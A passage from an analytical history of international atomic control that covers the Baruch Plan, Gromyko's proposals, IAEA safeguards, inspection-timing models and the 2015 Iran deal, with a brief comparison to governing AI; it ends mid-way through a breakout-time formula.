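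Baruch's 12 months was the time needed to produce one bomb, whereas Barnard and colleagues had estimated a year or more to produce enough bombs to affect a war. Baruch gave no calculation either, and he weakened his own figure by adding that presumably no nation would think of starting a war with only one bomb. On that reasoning, other states would have more than 12 months before the violator gained a lasting advantage, and a year already leaves time for some debate.

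The case of secret preparation supports Baruch's urgency better. He gave no public estimate of the warning time in that case, but privately he put it at three months to a year. It is unclear what the lower figure was based on. Baruch did not mention it, but there is also a good reason to measure the time to a first bomb. Governments would be much more reluctant to attack a violator that could destroy one of their cities in return, so the chance to punish it without heavy losses may end once it has one bomb, even if the danger of an unprovoked war comes later.

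### The American dispute over automatic penalties

The Americans disagreed about penalties before Baruch gave his speech. When his team met the Acheson and Lilienthal groups to settle the American position, everyone in those groups opposed sanctions. They conceded that their plan was only a warning device and argued that absolute security was unattainable. Baruch thought that, in that case, the American people should know how little the warning amounted to.

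The objections continued after the speech. In *Memorandum*, State Department official Doyle (1946) advised Acheson that it was unwise to take up enforcement while the commission was still exploring what an international authority should do. According to TIME's *International*, delegates received the speech warmly but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

Acheson gave the fullest version of the case against Baruch on 2 November 1946, in a three-hour conversation with a State Department adviser, which Ross describes in *Memorandum of Conversation*. He said that no sanction against a state was automatic, because no marshal or sheriff can enforce the law on governments. Small powers were not the problem, he said, and everyone in the United States had the Soviet Union in mind as the violator. If it broke the treaty, he argued, the members would divide almost at once into two blocs of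 roughly equal strength, and there would be war. He added that the United States already faced that situation without a treaty. Acheson called the talk of enforcement "paper talk", because what counted was whether governments would act.

His objection concerns *E*, the time a response needs to work. Under any voting rule, even one that let the Council decide in a day, the response would be a war between two evenly matched alliances, and the violator might finish its bombs long before the war ended.

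Acheson's argument is strong for the Soviet Union but has little bearing on other states. The six states that the IAEA had found in violation by 2014 were all much weaker than a great power, and outsiders could put pressure on them without starting a world war. Acheson himself told Ross that the United States obviously had to set up an enforcement system but should not rely on it too heavily.

Baruch's side replied that a treaty without sanctions would deceive the public, because people who read that their government had outlawed the bomb would wrongly think themselves protected. Baruch told the commission that it would be "a deception" to hide that punishment was central to the security system. Governments had tried simple renunciation before, he said, and it had failed. Acheson made nearly the same accusation against Baruch, because he thought a promise to enforce the treaty against a great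 power would mislead Americans just as badly. Each was right about the other's weak point, since the consultants' plan depended on governments choosing to act on a warning and Baruch's depended on them keeping a promise to act.

After a talk with Robert Oppenheimer in April 1946, Baruch's deputy, Hancock, noted in *Memorandum of Conversation* that Oppenheimer seemed to have great faith that the American people would act quickly against a violator. Hancock was skeptical. He wrote that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming in the 1930s, yet the other countries did not prepare, and he doubted that they would have gone to war even with official information. He called this the crux of the issue.

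Hancock's example is a good objection to a plan that offers only warning, but it also weakens the case for penalties. The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany to rearm beyond set limits, and the powers that could have enforced those limits militarily did not. A written penalty might make inaction more embarrassing and would give a government that wanted to act legal grounds to do so, but it would not make governments willing to fight.

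Supporters of penalties could answer that an effective penalty deters violations and so never has to be used. Baruch had asked senior officers for advice in May, and Admiral William Leahy, the president's military chief of staff, replied that fear of punishment was the only promising way to make people want to comply. He recommended automatic and certain punishment by majority vote of the Council, and thought that even an aggressive state would hesitate to use atomic bombs if it expected retaliation in kind. General Spaatz also supported sanctions, but General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz doubted that they would be effective or acceptable.

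Leahy's argument avoids the problem of *E*, because deterrence works before the violation. It is most convincing for the case he described, an atomic attack, which no one could miss and other countries would have strong reasons to avenge. A state that had only seized a plant might reasonably doubt that anyone would start an atomic war over it.

By the autumn Baruch's staff were looking for a way around the veto quarrel. They considered Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence against armed attack, and hoped to read it as an obligation as well as a right. The American delegation had already suggested that the treaty might extend "armed attack" to cover some preliminary steps towards an atomic attack, so that states could respond without waiting for the Security Council. Acheson did not think the idea very important, and on his own reasoning it made little difference,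 since the response would still be a war. He also doubted that Baruch had the ten votes he was counting on and said that the British disagreed with Baruch, but Kihss (1946) reported that ten members voted for the commission's report on 30 December.

### The staged transfer and the American bombs

The United States offered to give up its bombs, but only late in the process. Baruch said that once a control system was working and the treaty had established penalties, bomb-making would stop, governments would dispose of existing bombs under its terms, and the Authority would receive full information on producing atomic energy. The survey and takeover of raw materials would come near the start.

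American officers read even this offer narrowly. At the August meeting with Baruch's team, Admiral Turner pointed out that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy its bombs, although the public seemed to think it had. General Groves found that the stages would take at least five years, even if they overlapped. General Ridgway took the policy to mean that the United States would give up its bombs only after every nation had proved its good faith at every stage. Leahy had advised against any treaty limiting American bomb production until the Allies had ratified peace treaties with their former enemies and tests had shown that inspection was effective.

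Someone would also have to certify that each stage was complete. According to the State Department notes, Hancock warned that the United States could not keep this decision to itself. General Kenney suggested giving it to the Military Staff Committee, in which officers of the five permanent members advise the Security Council, and saw it as an advantage that this would retain the veto. Ferdinand Eberstadt, another of Baruch's associates, thought this a very good suggestion, at least for certain conditions. The United States could then have blocked the step that took away its bombs, under a plan that gave the Soviet Union no veto over penalties against it.

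The transition therefore looked different to a state without bombs than it did to Washington. That state would admit surveyors, accept limits on its own programme and face penalties without a veto, while the United States kept its bombs and perhaps went on making more. If the United States then changed its mind, there would be no breakout to detect. It already had the weapon, so its breakout time was zero and no response could meet the timing condition. The other members would have to trust the United States for five years or longer, even though, according to the plan, nobody should have to trust a rival.

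Americans replied that they were the ones making the sacrifice. In an October speech Baruch asked why America alone should disarm for the sake of goodwill. Vannevar Bush, the wartime head of American military research and a member of Acheson's committee, had argued that an immediate transfer would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior, because it had kept its large armies while the United States had demobilised quickly and depended on the bomb. That is a serious reason for stages, but it does not explain why the state with the bombs should also help decide when the stages end.

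Baruch believed that America could get what it wanted if it insisted, because "we've got it and they haven't", according to *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005). Asked on 20 June whether the American position was fixed, Truman told reporters that of course there would be negotiation, according to a Truman Library transcript (1946). By August, however, Hancock was assuring the officers that the United States had no intention whatever of compromising the plan's basic principles. Summerscales reports that Oppenheimer later called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

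### Which parts depend on the veto and which on military power

Baruch's team had not decided whether the final system should include any bombs. At the August meeting, a Mr Gordon said that the warning period would be very short if bombs existed, and considerably longer if governments destroyed them all and made possession illegal. Admiral Turner replied that reprisal would be quicker and more effective if bombs remained. In terms of the timing condition, abolishing the bombs lengthens both *B*, the breakout time, and *E*. General Lemnitzer feared that if no international body had bombs, a nation would gain more by getting them first.

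General Cabell raised a compromise in which several powers would each hold some of the bombs' components and the Security Council could call them in. The officers objected that a great power could veto the call, and that having to assemble the bombs would lose the advantage of instant use. According to the State Department notes, the second problem would remain even if a simple majority could give the order. Some of Baruch's own military advisers therefore considered the response too slow even under his preferred voting rule.

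The veto mattered less if the violator was a small country without a powerful friend, because none of the five permanent members had much reason to protect it and the Council could act under the existing rules. One of the people drafting the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had imagined such a case, in which the ruler of a fictional Ruritania sends soldiers to throw the Authority's staff out of a plant. The member countries go to war with conventional weapons, starting with an air attack on the plant, and a breakout time of a year would give them ample time to do so.

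Baruch's clause would have mattered most when the violator was a small state whose patron was willing to veto penalties but not to fight for it. Such a patron gives up almost nothing by casting a veto, which can delay a collective response indefinitely. Without the veto, other states would get legal authority in time to use it, and reluctant members would face more pressure to join them. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal designed snapback with the same problem in mind, though it gets around the veto in a different way.

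Against a great power, the clause could establish that the violator was in the wrong, and it might win over some undecided countries. Beyond that, enforcement depended on military strength. While only the United States had bombs, it could threaten a violator whether or not the Council voted. Once the bombs were gone, the members would have had to stop a large, well-armed country with conventional forces, within a year and probably less. Baruch had no plan for this. The strategic balance he had retained from the consultants' proposal was more useful here because it did not depend on a vote.

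## Prohibition first: the Soviet proposals and the failure of the negotiations

The Soviet Union answered Baruch five days after his speech. On 19 June 1946 Andrei Gromyko, its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that states outlaw atomic weapons at once and work out supervision afterwards. Over the next two years the Soviet government accepted more inspection but kept insisting that the ban come first.

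### Gromyko's draft convention

*The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Potyarkin and Kortunov 1986), an official Soviet collection, reprints the draft convention's eight short articles. States would pledge never to use atomic weapons and to stop making and storing them. They would have three months to destroy all their atomic weapons, finished or unfinished, and six months to pass laws severely punishing anyone who broke the ban. Any violation would be a grave international crime against humanity.

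Both deadlines would have run from the day the convention took effect. It could take effect only after the Security Council approved it and half the signatories, including all five permanent members, ratified it, so any one of the five could have blocked it. Gromyko also kept the veto over penalties.

The draft provided for no inspectors. In *A forerunner of the NPT?*, Bertrand Goldschmidt, the scientific adviser to the French delegation at the talks, calls this the very opposite of international inspection, because each state would have had to ensure its own compliance. A national law might stop a company or a rogue general from building a bomb, but it would do little to stop the government itself.

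Goldschmidt also says the draft amounted to unilateral American disarmament. The United States was the only country with bombs, about half a dozen in mid-1946. But the draft did not require it to close the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and its engineers would still have known how to build a bomb. After destroying its weapons, the United States would have had the shortest breakout time of any country, and the Soviet Union would have had no inspectors to warn it if the Americans started building bombs again.

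### Why Moscow wanted the ban first

Gromyko's basic argument, made at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), was that inspectors exist to enforce a prohibition, so it made no sense to set them up before states had agreed on one. He answered the objection that a state might sign and then cheat by saying that this was true of any international agreement, and that states still sign them. This is a poor answer for atomic weapons. A state usually has time to retaliate when a partner breaks a trade treaty, but if it has scrapped its bombs, it may not discover a violation until the violator is armed.

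Gromyko's complaint about the American timetable was stronger. The United States wanted control of uranium deposits to begin early but would not set a date for control of the plants that made nuclear fuel. Gromyko said that when the Soviet delegation asked for one, the Americans replied that the stages were a separate question for later. The Soviet delegate Vyshinsky (1947), in *Text of Speech Delivered by A.Y. Vyshinsky at the General Assembly*, concluded that every country except the United States would come under control immediately. General Groves privately estimated that the stages would take at least five years, which suggests that Vyshinsky was not far wrong.

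The Soviet government also expected to lose votes in any control authority. Six governments announced their approval of the American proposals at the meeting where Gromyko presented his draft, according to a telegram from the US ambassador in Moscow (Smith, 1946, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*). Vyshinsky told the General Assembly that his country could not count on the goodwill of the majority. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had already given an example at the UN General Assembly's *Forty-second Plenary Meeting* (1946), where he complained that the Security Council had kept the question of Soviet troops in Iran on its agenda after the troops had left and both governments had asked it to drop the matter.

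An unfriendly majority would have had power over Soviet industry. When Western delegations worked out the American plan in detail in 1947, they gave the international agency the right to set quotas for uranium mining and nuclear energy production in every country. A country that relied on nuclear power would have depended on the agency's decisions for part of its electricity. Vyshinsky could also quote British atomic scientists, who had objected that an agency owning the plants could decide which countries were allowed to build them.

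Secrecy was another reason, and it made the early uranium surveys especially unwelcome. According to Goldschmidt, the Soviet Union relied on hiding the locations of its military and industrial sites for protection against American atomic attack.

The Americans and their allies replied that a ban without controls gives no warning of cheating. Under Gromyko's sequence, the United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months, possibly while governments were still negotiating over what inspectors could see. Detection (*D*) would have depended on national intelligence services, and Moscow could have stalled on the control treaty once the bombs were gone. In November 1949, according to United Nations records, the American delegation was still objecting that the Soviet plan was a prohibition without effective means of enforcement.

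The American sequence carried a similar risk for Moscow, which could not have taken back what the surveyors had learned. Carrying out both steps at once would have helped only partly, because a government can dismantle a few bombs much faster than an international body can build an inspectorate for a whole industry.

### The technical finding and the vote of December 1946

The commission had 12 members and decided by majority, so the Soviet Union and its one ally, Poland, could not win a contested vote. By July 1946 the commission's members disagreed over whether to negotiate a ban by itself or as part of a general plan with controls. They set the question aside and asked a committee of scientists, one from each member country, whether effective control was possible.

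The scientists met almost daily in August and unanimously adopted their answer on 26 September. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) reproduces it. They found no basis in the available scientific facts for supposing that effective control was "not technologically feasible". They did not consider whether control was politically feasible, and they recommended no particular system. They thought safeguards at mines should not be too difficult, but that plants making concentrated nuclear fuel needed special attention because their product could be used directly in bombs.

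The Soviet scientist voted in favour, with the reservation that the committee had worked from limited and incomplete information and that most of its conclusions were therefore hypothetical. The committee's report acknowledged the gaps. In any case, its finding settled little, because a technically feasible system can still give too little warning, and the governments disagreed about how much control was enough.

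During the autumn the Soviet delegation changed its position on inspection. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, traces the change using cables from Stalin's files. On 12 October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, complained to Molotov and Lavrentii Beria that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and appeared to oppose verification altogether. About two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Molotov then reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting control, and asked to add permanent control with special inspection bodies to the proposals. Stalin agreed on 9 November.

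On 14 December the General Assembly unanimously passed a resolution that used most of the wording Molotov wanted. It called for both a ban and a system of inspection but did not settle which should come first.

The dispute over the veto had also narrowed. Kihss reported in the New York Herald Tribune that Gromyko accepted majority decisions in daily inspection work and objected only to removing the veto over punishment. Baruch insisted on a vote anyway. On 30 December the commission adopted a report that followed his principles and made the ban one part of a general control treaty, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

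The vote had little practical effect because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. OSTI's *international control*, part of a US Energy Department history, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947. The Council still asked the commission to continue, and Western diplomats spent much of that year drafting the details. According to Goldschmidt, the Americans knew the work was unrealistic, since they never considered carrying out the plan without the Soviet Union.

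### What inspectors could have seen under the 1947 proposals

On 11 June 1947 Gromyko presented a control plan to accompany the ban. Governments would keep their mines and plants, and an International Control Commission with its own international staff would inspect them. The table compares this with the plan the Western majority was then drafting, as Goldschmidt describes it.

| | Soviet proposals | Majority plan |
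|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | States own and run them | An international agency owns and runs them |
| Uranium | States own it, and inspectors check mines and stocks | States own ore in the ground, and the agency owns it once mined |
| Checks on hidden work | Special investigations when there is suspicion of a violation | Extensive rights to look for undeclared activity anywhere |
| Research by the control body | Peaceful uses only | May include explosive devices |
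| Response to a violation | Recommendations to the Security Council, which keeps the veto | Penalties without a veto |
| American bombs | Destroyed under a ban that takes effect before the control treaty | Surrendered at the end of the transition |

The Soviet proposals would have let inspectors enter any facility that mined, produced, stored or used atomic materials. Inspectors could have weighed and analysed the materials, checked them against the accounts, and demanded explanations from governments. Goldschmidt considers this more comprehensive than the inspections that most countries later accepted under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which exempt uranium mines.

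But inspectors would have visited only at intervals. Gromyko ruled out a continuous presence because he considered it management rather than inspection. If visits were six months apart, a plant manager who diverted material the day after one visit could have six months before anyone measured the shortfall. Inspectors could also study production only as far as necessary to control the use of the material, which left room to argue over what was necessary.

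The proposals were even weaker against undeclared plants. Special investigations were meant for suspected violations, but the proposals did not say who would decide whether a suspicion was strong enough to justify one. The right of access covered atomic facilities, so a government hiding an enrichment plant would deny that the building was one, and inspectors would have had to settle that question before they could enter. If they found a violation, they could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the violator or its ally might have a veto.

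### Rejection, impasse and the Soviet test

The day after Gromyko's presentation, Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues in Paris that the chance of a general agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. He thought the plan deserved serious study. The commission discussed it at only a few meetings, and on 5 April 1948 the majority rejected it by nine votes to two.

Experts from Britain, Canada, China and France, including Goldschmidt, had drafted the objections to the Soviet scheme. They argued that it could not prevent governments from diverting material, had no effective means of finding hidden plants, and did not provide for prompt enforcement. They also objected that Moscow would not accept even this "feeble scheme of control" until all atomic weapons had been banned and destroyed. In terms of the timing condition, they expected both detection (*D*) and the decision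 on a response (*C*) to take too long.

On 17 May 1948, after nearly two years and more than 200 meetings, the commission reported an impasse. The United States proposed suspending the commission's work. In the UN Security Council the Ukrainian delegate, Dmitri Manuilsky, called the proposal an attempt to wreck the General Assembly's resolutions of 1946.

In September the Soviet Union asked the General Assembly to recommend a ban on atomic weapons, an international control body, and a one-third cut in the great powers' armed forces within a year. Potyarkin and Kortunov describe this as an offer to begin the ban and the controls at the same time, which would have met part of the Western objection. But Moscow still saw little value in controls on their own. In a November directive, included in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, it told its delegation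 that production quotas were useless without a ban.

The Soviet test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly that the two sides had been bargaining over. Goldschmidt recalls that the Western delegations suspected the Soviet Union of playing for time but did not realise how close it was to a bomb. Most scientific experts had predicted that it would need three to six years, but governments disbelieved or forgot the forecast, and many scientists kept treating the test as several years away as the years passed. Moscow offered permanent rather than periodic control in 1952, according to Potyarkin and Kortunov, but by then both sides had bombs to hide.

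### Did Stalin want an agreement?

In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, so the terms of the American plan cannot have caused it. The first Soviet reactor started up six days before the vote of December 1946. Holloway concludes that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. They wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and a coherent counterproposal served that purpose even if nobody accepted it.

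Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. He added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. Gromyko's account is important evidence because he conducted the negotiations himself, but he was judging from memory what another man would have done.

The bomb programme does not prove that the Soviet offers were insincere. The United States also kept building bombs during the talks and had about two dozen by mid-1948, and a government that doubts it will get a treaty has reason to prepare for failure. The cables are better evidence, because Molotov proposed adding inspection after the Americans had criticised its absence. However, most of them date from the last three months of 1946, so they cannot show what Stalin would have done if the West had agreed to negotiate on the June 1947 proposals. Goldschmidt suggests that the Soviet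 leadership may have felt safe offering inspection because it was sure the West would refuse to disarm first.

### Why the talks failed, and what one failure can show

Potyarkin and Kortunov blame only American leaders, as one would expect from an official Soviet publication. Zaidi and Dafoe instead judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would probably not have saved the talks. The two governments had very different expectations and conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust between them had been growing since early 1945. They add that by mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had for the talks.

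The record supports them on the veto, which popular accounts often treat as the obstacle. Removing Baruch's clause would have left the disputes over international ownership and over who disarmed first unresolved. The West objected to the 1947 Soviet proposals for their weak inspection and for putting prohibition first, as well as for their lack of enforcement.

Goldschmidt thinks that the West may nevertheless have missed a chance. If negotiations on inspection had been well advanced by the time of the Soviet test, he argues, they might have led to a treaty that left two powers with a limited number of bombs, before anyone had built a hydrogen bomb. He does not believe that either power would have renounced the bomb in 1948. Such a treaty was unlikely, because it would have required Stalin to admit inspectors during the Cold War and Washington to accept a Soviet bomb, but it was still more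 plausible than complete abolition.

He also points out that he and his colleagues had called it completely unrealistic to expect states to renounce atomic weapons without an assurance that nobody else could make them. By 1986, 127 states without nuclear weapons had renounced them by joining the NPT. This supports his case less than it seems to, because those states had no bombs to destroy, while the question in 1948 was whether the only nuclear power would give up its bombs while facing its main rival.

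The talks failed before any system existed, so they provide no direct evidence on whether international ownership, periodic inspection or penalties without a veto would have caught or stopped a violator. The causes of the failure were also all present at once, which makes it impossible to tell from this case how much each contributed. But the great powers had a unanimous technical finding, a unanimous General Assembly resolution and the recent example of Hiroshima, and they still failed to agree, which shows that a recognised danger and a technically feasible remedy are not always enough to produce an agreement.

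Zaidi and Dafoe warn against concluding much from the outcome, because one large shock to the decision-makers might have changed it. They also hold that the failure was overdetermined. Both views can be right if better drafting could not have saved the talks but a change of leader or a war scare might have. They recommend studying how officials formed their beliefs and reacted to information. This is harder to do for the Soviet side, because historians have written much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

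They also list differences between the politics of 1946 and those of controlling AI, some of which may make agreement on AI harder and others easier. Governments in 1946 had just come through a world war and had seen what the bomb did to two cities, whereas AI may not cause any comparably visible harm before governments have to decide. But the United States and the Soviet Union had incompatible economic systems and knew less about each other than the great powers do now, which made agreement harder than it might be today.

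## National programmes under inspection: nuclear safeguards and the one-year target of the Iran deal

After the talks of 1946–48 failed, governments settled for an arrangement that the consultants of 1946 had called hopeless, in which each state runs its own nuclear industry and international inspectors check that no material goes into bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has existed since 1957, so this approach has a long record, unlike the earlier plans. In most countries, inspectors only try to detect any diversion of material in time. In the 2015 deal with Iran, negotiators also tried to give inspectors more time by limiting what Iran could own and run.

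### An inspectorate without mines or plants

The IAEA does not own mines, run dangerous plants or research atomic explosives, as the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 would have done. Its Statute, quoted in Fisher (2023), requires it to ensure that nuclear assistance given through the agency does not further any military purpose, and allows it to inspect other activities when states ask. In its early years it could therefore inspect only what governments chose to submit.

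The NPT requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, including inspections, on all their nuclear material. Their safeguards agreements follow the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states voluntarily let the IAEA inspect selected facilities, and India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on particular items, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

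The IAEA system also has no strategic balance, because governments have built enrichment plants wherever they chose. A state that expels the inspectors keeps its plants and uranium, and most of its neighbours have nothing comparable.

Enforcement is closer to what the Soviet Union wanted in 1947 than to Baruch's plan. Under its Statute, the IAEA notifies the Security Council of questions within the Council's competence, and any permanent member can veto action there. The safeguards agreements also contain an exemption that neither side proposed in the 1940s. A state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use other than explosives, such as fuelling submarines, if it first makes an arrangement with the IAEA.

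### Declarations, accounts and seals

A government must tell the IAEA about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one, and must declare its nuclear material. Inspectors then check the building against the design and the material against the accounts.

To account for nuclear material, inspectors take the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what they find. At a power station they can mostly count fuel assemblies, but at a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, every measurement has an error and the two figures never match exactly. If a plant processes 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error could be as much as 8 kilograms, which is the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium. Accounting alone could not then rule out that enough plutonium for a bomb had gone missing.

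Between inspectors' visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a container or moved fuel. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways a state might try to evade these checks. The state could falsify records, replace fuel with dummies, borrow material from another plant while inspectors are present, or obstruct their access. Obstruction at least gives a warning, although an operator can usually offer an innocent reason for it.

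### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA plans its inspections around how much material one bomb might need and how quickly a state could turn that material into bomb components. The quantities and conversion times below come from the 2022 glossary. The last column gives the detection goals the IAEA has traditionally used.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
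|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium (20% or more), as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | About one month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | Same | 1–3 weeks | About one month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | Same | 1–3 months | About three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | About one year |

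The conversion times assume that the violator already has the workshops it needs, has rehearsed with substitute materials, and has built and tested the other parts of the bomb. They exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

An earlier edition of the glossary, which the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center quotes, required detection times to correspond approximately to conversion times. But the one-month detection goal for metal is three or four times the conversion time, so a state that takes bomb-grade metal the day after a visit could have finished components before the next one. Detection (*D*) alone can therefore exceed the breakout time (*B*), even when inspectors meet their goal. More frequent visits would help, but would still leave governments little time to decide on a response and make it work. This is a strong argument for limiting who holds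 such material, as the Iran deal later did.

These goals have become less uniform. Since the early 2000s the IAEA has increasingly tailored inspections to each state, and it may accept longer detection times where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

### Why surprise shortens the delay

Inspectors can also gain time by being unpredictable. Suppose they examine a plant thoroughly every 31 December, can make one extra visit during the year, and detect any violation whenever they visit. A violator wants as many months as possible before discovery. Without the extra visit, it starts on 1 January and has twelve months.

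If the inspectors announce a visit for the end of June, the violator gets six months without an inspection, either by starting in January or by waiting until they have left and starting in July. No other fixed date is better for the inspectors. A visit at the end of April, for example, would leave eight months afterwards.

Suppose the inspectors secretly toss a coin to decide whether to visit at the end of April or the end of July, and the violator must fix its starting date in advance. If it starts on 1 January, it gets four or seven months, an average of 5.5. If it starts on 1 May, it gets three months if the visit is still to come and eight if it has already happened, again an average of 5.5. If it starts on 1 August, it gets five. The violator's best average falls from 6 months to 5.5, with no additional inspections.

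The inspectors can do better by choosing from many possible dates. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the general solution, in which the inspectors pick a date at random from roughly the first seven and a half months, with later dates more likely. This reduces the expected delay to 1/*e* of a year, or about 4.4 months. Avenhaus credits Diamond with this result, and credits Avenhaus and Canty (2005), in *Playing for time*, with the version in which the violator can see the visit and react. The same formulas also apply when the extra visit is less reliable, if false alarms are ignored.

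| Expected delay in months | Extra visit never misses | Extra visit misses half of violations |
|---|---|---|
| No extra visit | 12 | 12 |
| Violator sees the visit and can start afterwards | 6 | 8 |
| Violator must choose its date without knowing when the visit is | 4.4 | 7.3 |

Surprise shortens the delay before detection by about a month and a half if the inspection is reliable, but by less than a month if it misses half of all violations. It makes no difference if the violator can wait for the inspectors to leave. In that case, the delay from starting in January and the delay from starting after the visit always add up to twelve months, so one of them averages at least six however the inspectors choose the date. Unannounced visits therefore work best against violations that need long preparation, which a state cannot easily put off until the inspectors have gone.

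Surprise visits also reduce the penalty needed to deter a violation. In Avenhaus's model, a state complies if the penalty for being caught outweighs what it expects to gain before discovery. With a surprise visit, the penalty has to outweigh the gain from 4.4 months of undetected work instead of six.

### The Additional Protocol

A comprehensive safeguards agreement gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to verify that a state's declarations are complete as well as correct, according to UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020). In practice, the agency had concentrated on declared plants, but after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991, it began a reform called Programme 93+2, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

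A state that accepts the protocol has to report on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, ore-processing plants, and certain wastes that contain plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Inspectors can visit more places, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site. They can use this information to check whether activities in different parts of the industry are consistent with each other. If a mine produces more ore than the declared plants receive, the government has to explain where the rest went.

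The protocol is voluntary, so the states that refuse it may include the ones that other governments worry about most. According to an IAEA brochure, 136 states have one in force, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements.

If the IAEA finds no indication of diversion or undeclared work in a state that has accepted both agreements, it can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It may then inspect some facilities less intensively and concentrate its inspectors elsewhere. However, a government that decides to cheat after years of good behaviour would begin with lighter inspection than one already under suspicion.

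### From a finding in Vienna to the Security Council

Inspectors who find a violation can report it but cannot order a government to do anything. *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* describes the procedure. The inspectors report through the head of the safeguards department to the director general, who reports to the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to correct the violation and reports the case to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the Board may suspend or end the agency's assistance to it.

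The glossary defines non-compliance as a state's violation of its obligations under its safeguards agreement. That covers failures that vary widely in seriousness, so the Board, whose members are governments with their own interests, has to judge whether a particular failure is serious enough. The VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted only the six cases already known in 2014.

Referring Iran to the UN Security Council took years both times. The IAEA began investigating allegations of secret nuclear work in 2002, and its Board referred the matter to the Council in February 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). The Board found Iran in non-compliance again on 12 June 2025, over uranium traces at undeclared sites that the agency had spent years investigating. The Board did not report that finding to the Council until 9 September 2026, because the report required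 a separate resolution, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

The vote in September 2026 was 23 to 3, with Russia and China voting against. In *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, Davenport and Rostampour (2026) consider it unlikely that the Council will act, since both countries have a veto. After the 2006 referral, however, the Council ordered Iran to stop certain activities and imposed sanctions when Iran refused.

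The war that began the day after the 2025 finding explains part of the second delay, so fifteen months is not a typical interval. But the Board has no deadline even in calmer times. The finding and decision (*C* in the timing condition) can easily take longer than the one year that the Iran deal was designed to give other states.

### What Iran agreed to in 2015

Iran negotiated the deal, officially the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. In exchange for relief from sanctions, Iran accepted limits well beyond those of the NPT. The UN Security Council's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2016) lists these limits and their durations.

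| Commitment | Duration |
|---|---|
| At most 5,060 first-generation (IR-1) centrifuges installed for enrichment at Natanz | 10 years |
| At most 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to no more than 3.67% | 15 years |
| No uranium enrichment at the underground Fordow plant, where 1,044 centrifuges may remain | 15 years |
| No extraction of plutonium from spent fuel | 15 years |
| IAEA surveillance of centrifuge rotors and bellows, two key components | 20 years |
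| IAEA monitoring of all uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |

The first two limits lengthen the breakout time, and surveillance of ore and components shortens the detection time. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, to allow daily access to Natanz on request, and to let the IAEA install instruments that measure enrichment continuously.

Iran carried out the initial steps. It removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, about two-thirds of its total, and got rid of 98% of its enriched uranium, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It also removed the core of its reactor at Arak, which could have produced weapons-grade plutonium.

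The deal has a separate procedure for inspecting places that Iran has not declared, such as military sites. The IAEA first tells Iran why it is concerned and asks for an explanation. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the agency can request access, and the two sides have 14 days to agree. If they do not, a commission of the deal's parties has up to 7 days to advise on a solution, and Iran has 3 more days to carry it out, for a total of up to 24 days.

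The commission had eight members and needed only five votes, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China. On this one question, the negotiators achieved something Baruch had wanted, a decision that no single power could block. However, the 24 days run only from the formal request for access, and the text sets no deadline for the explanations that come before it. The commission also could not force Iran to grant access. If Iran ignored its decision, the other parties would have had to take the dispute further.

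### The arithmetic behind the year

Analysts measure enrichment in separative work units, which describe both the effort needed to enrich uranium and the amount of that effort a plant can supply in a year. A first estimate of breakout time needs only a division:

*breakout time = W / (N × s)*

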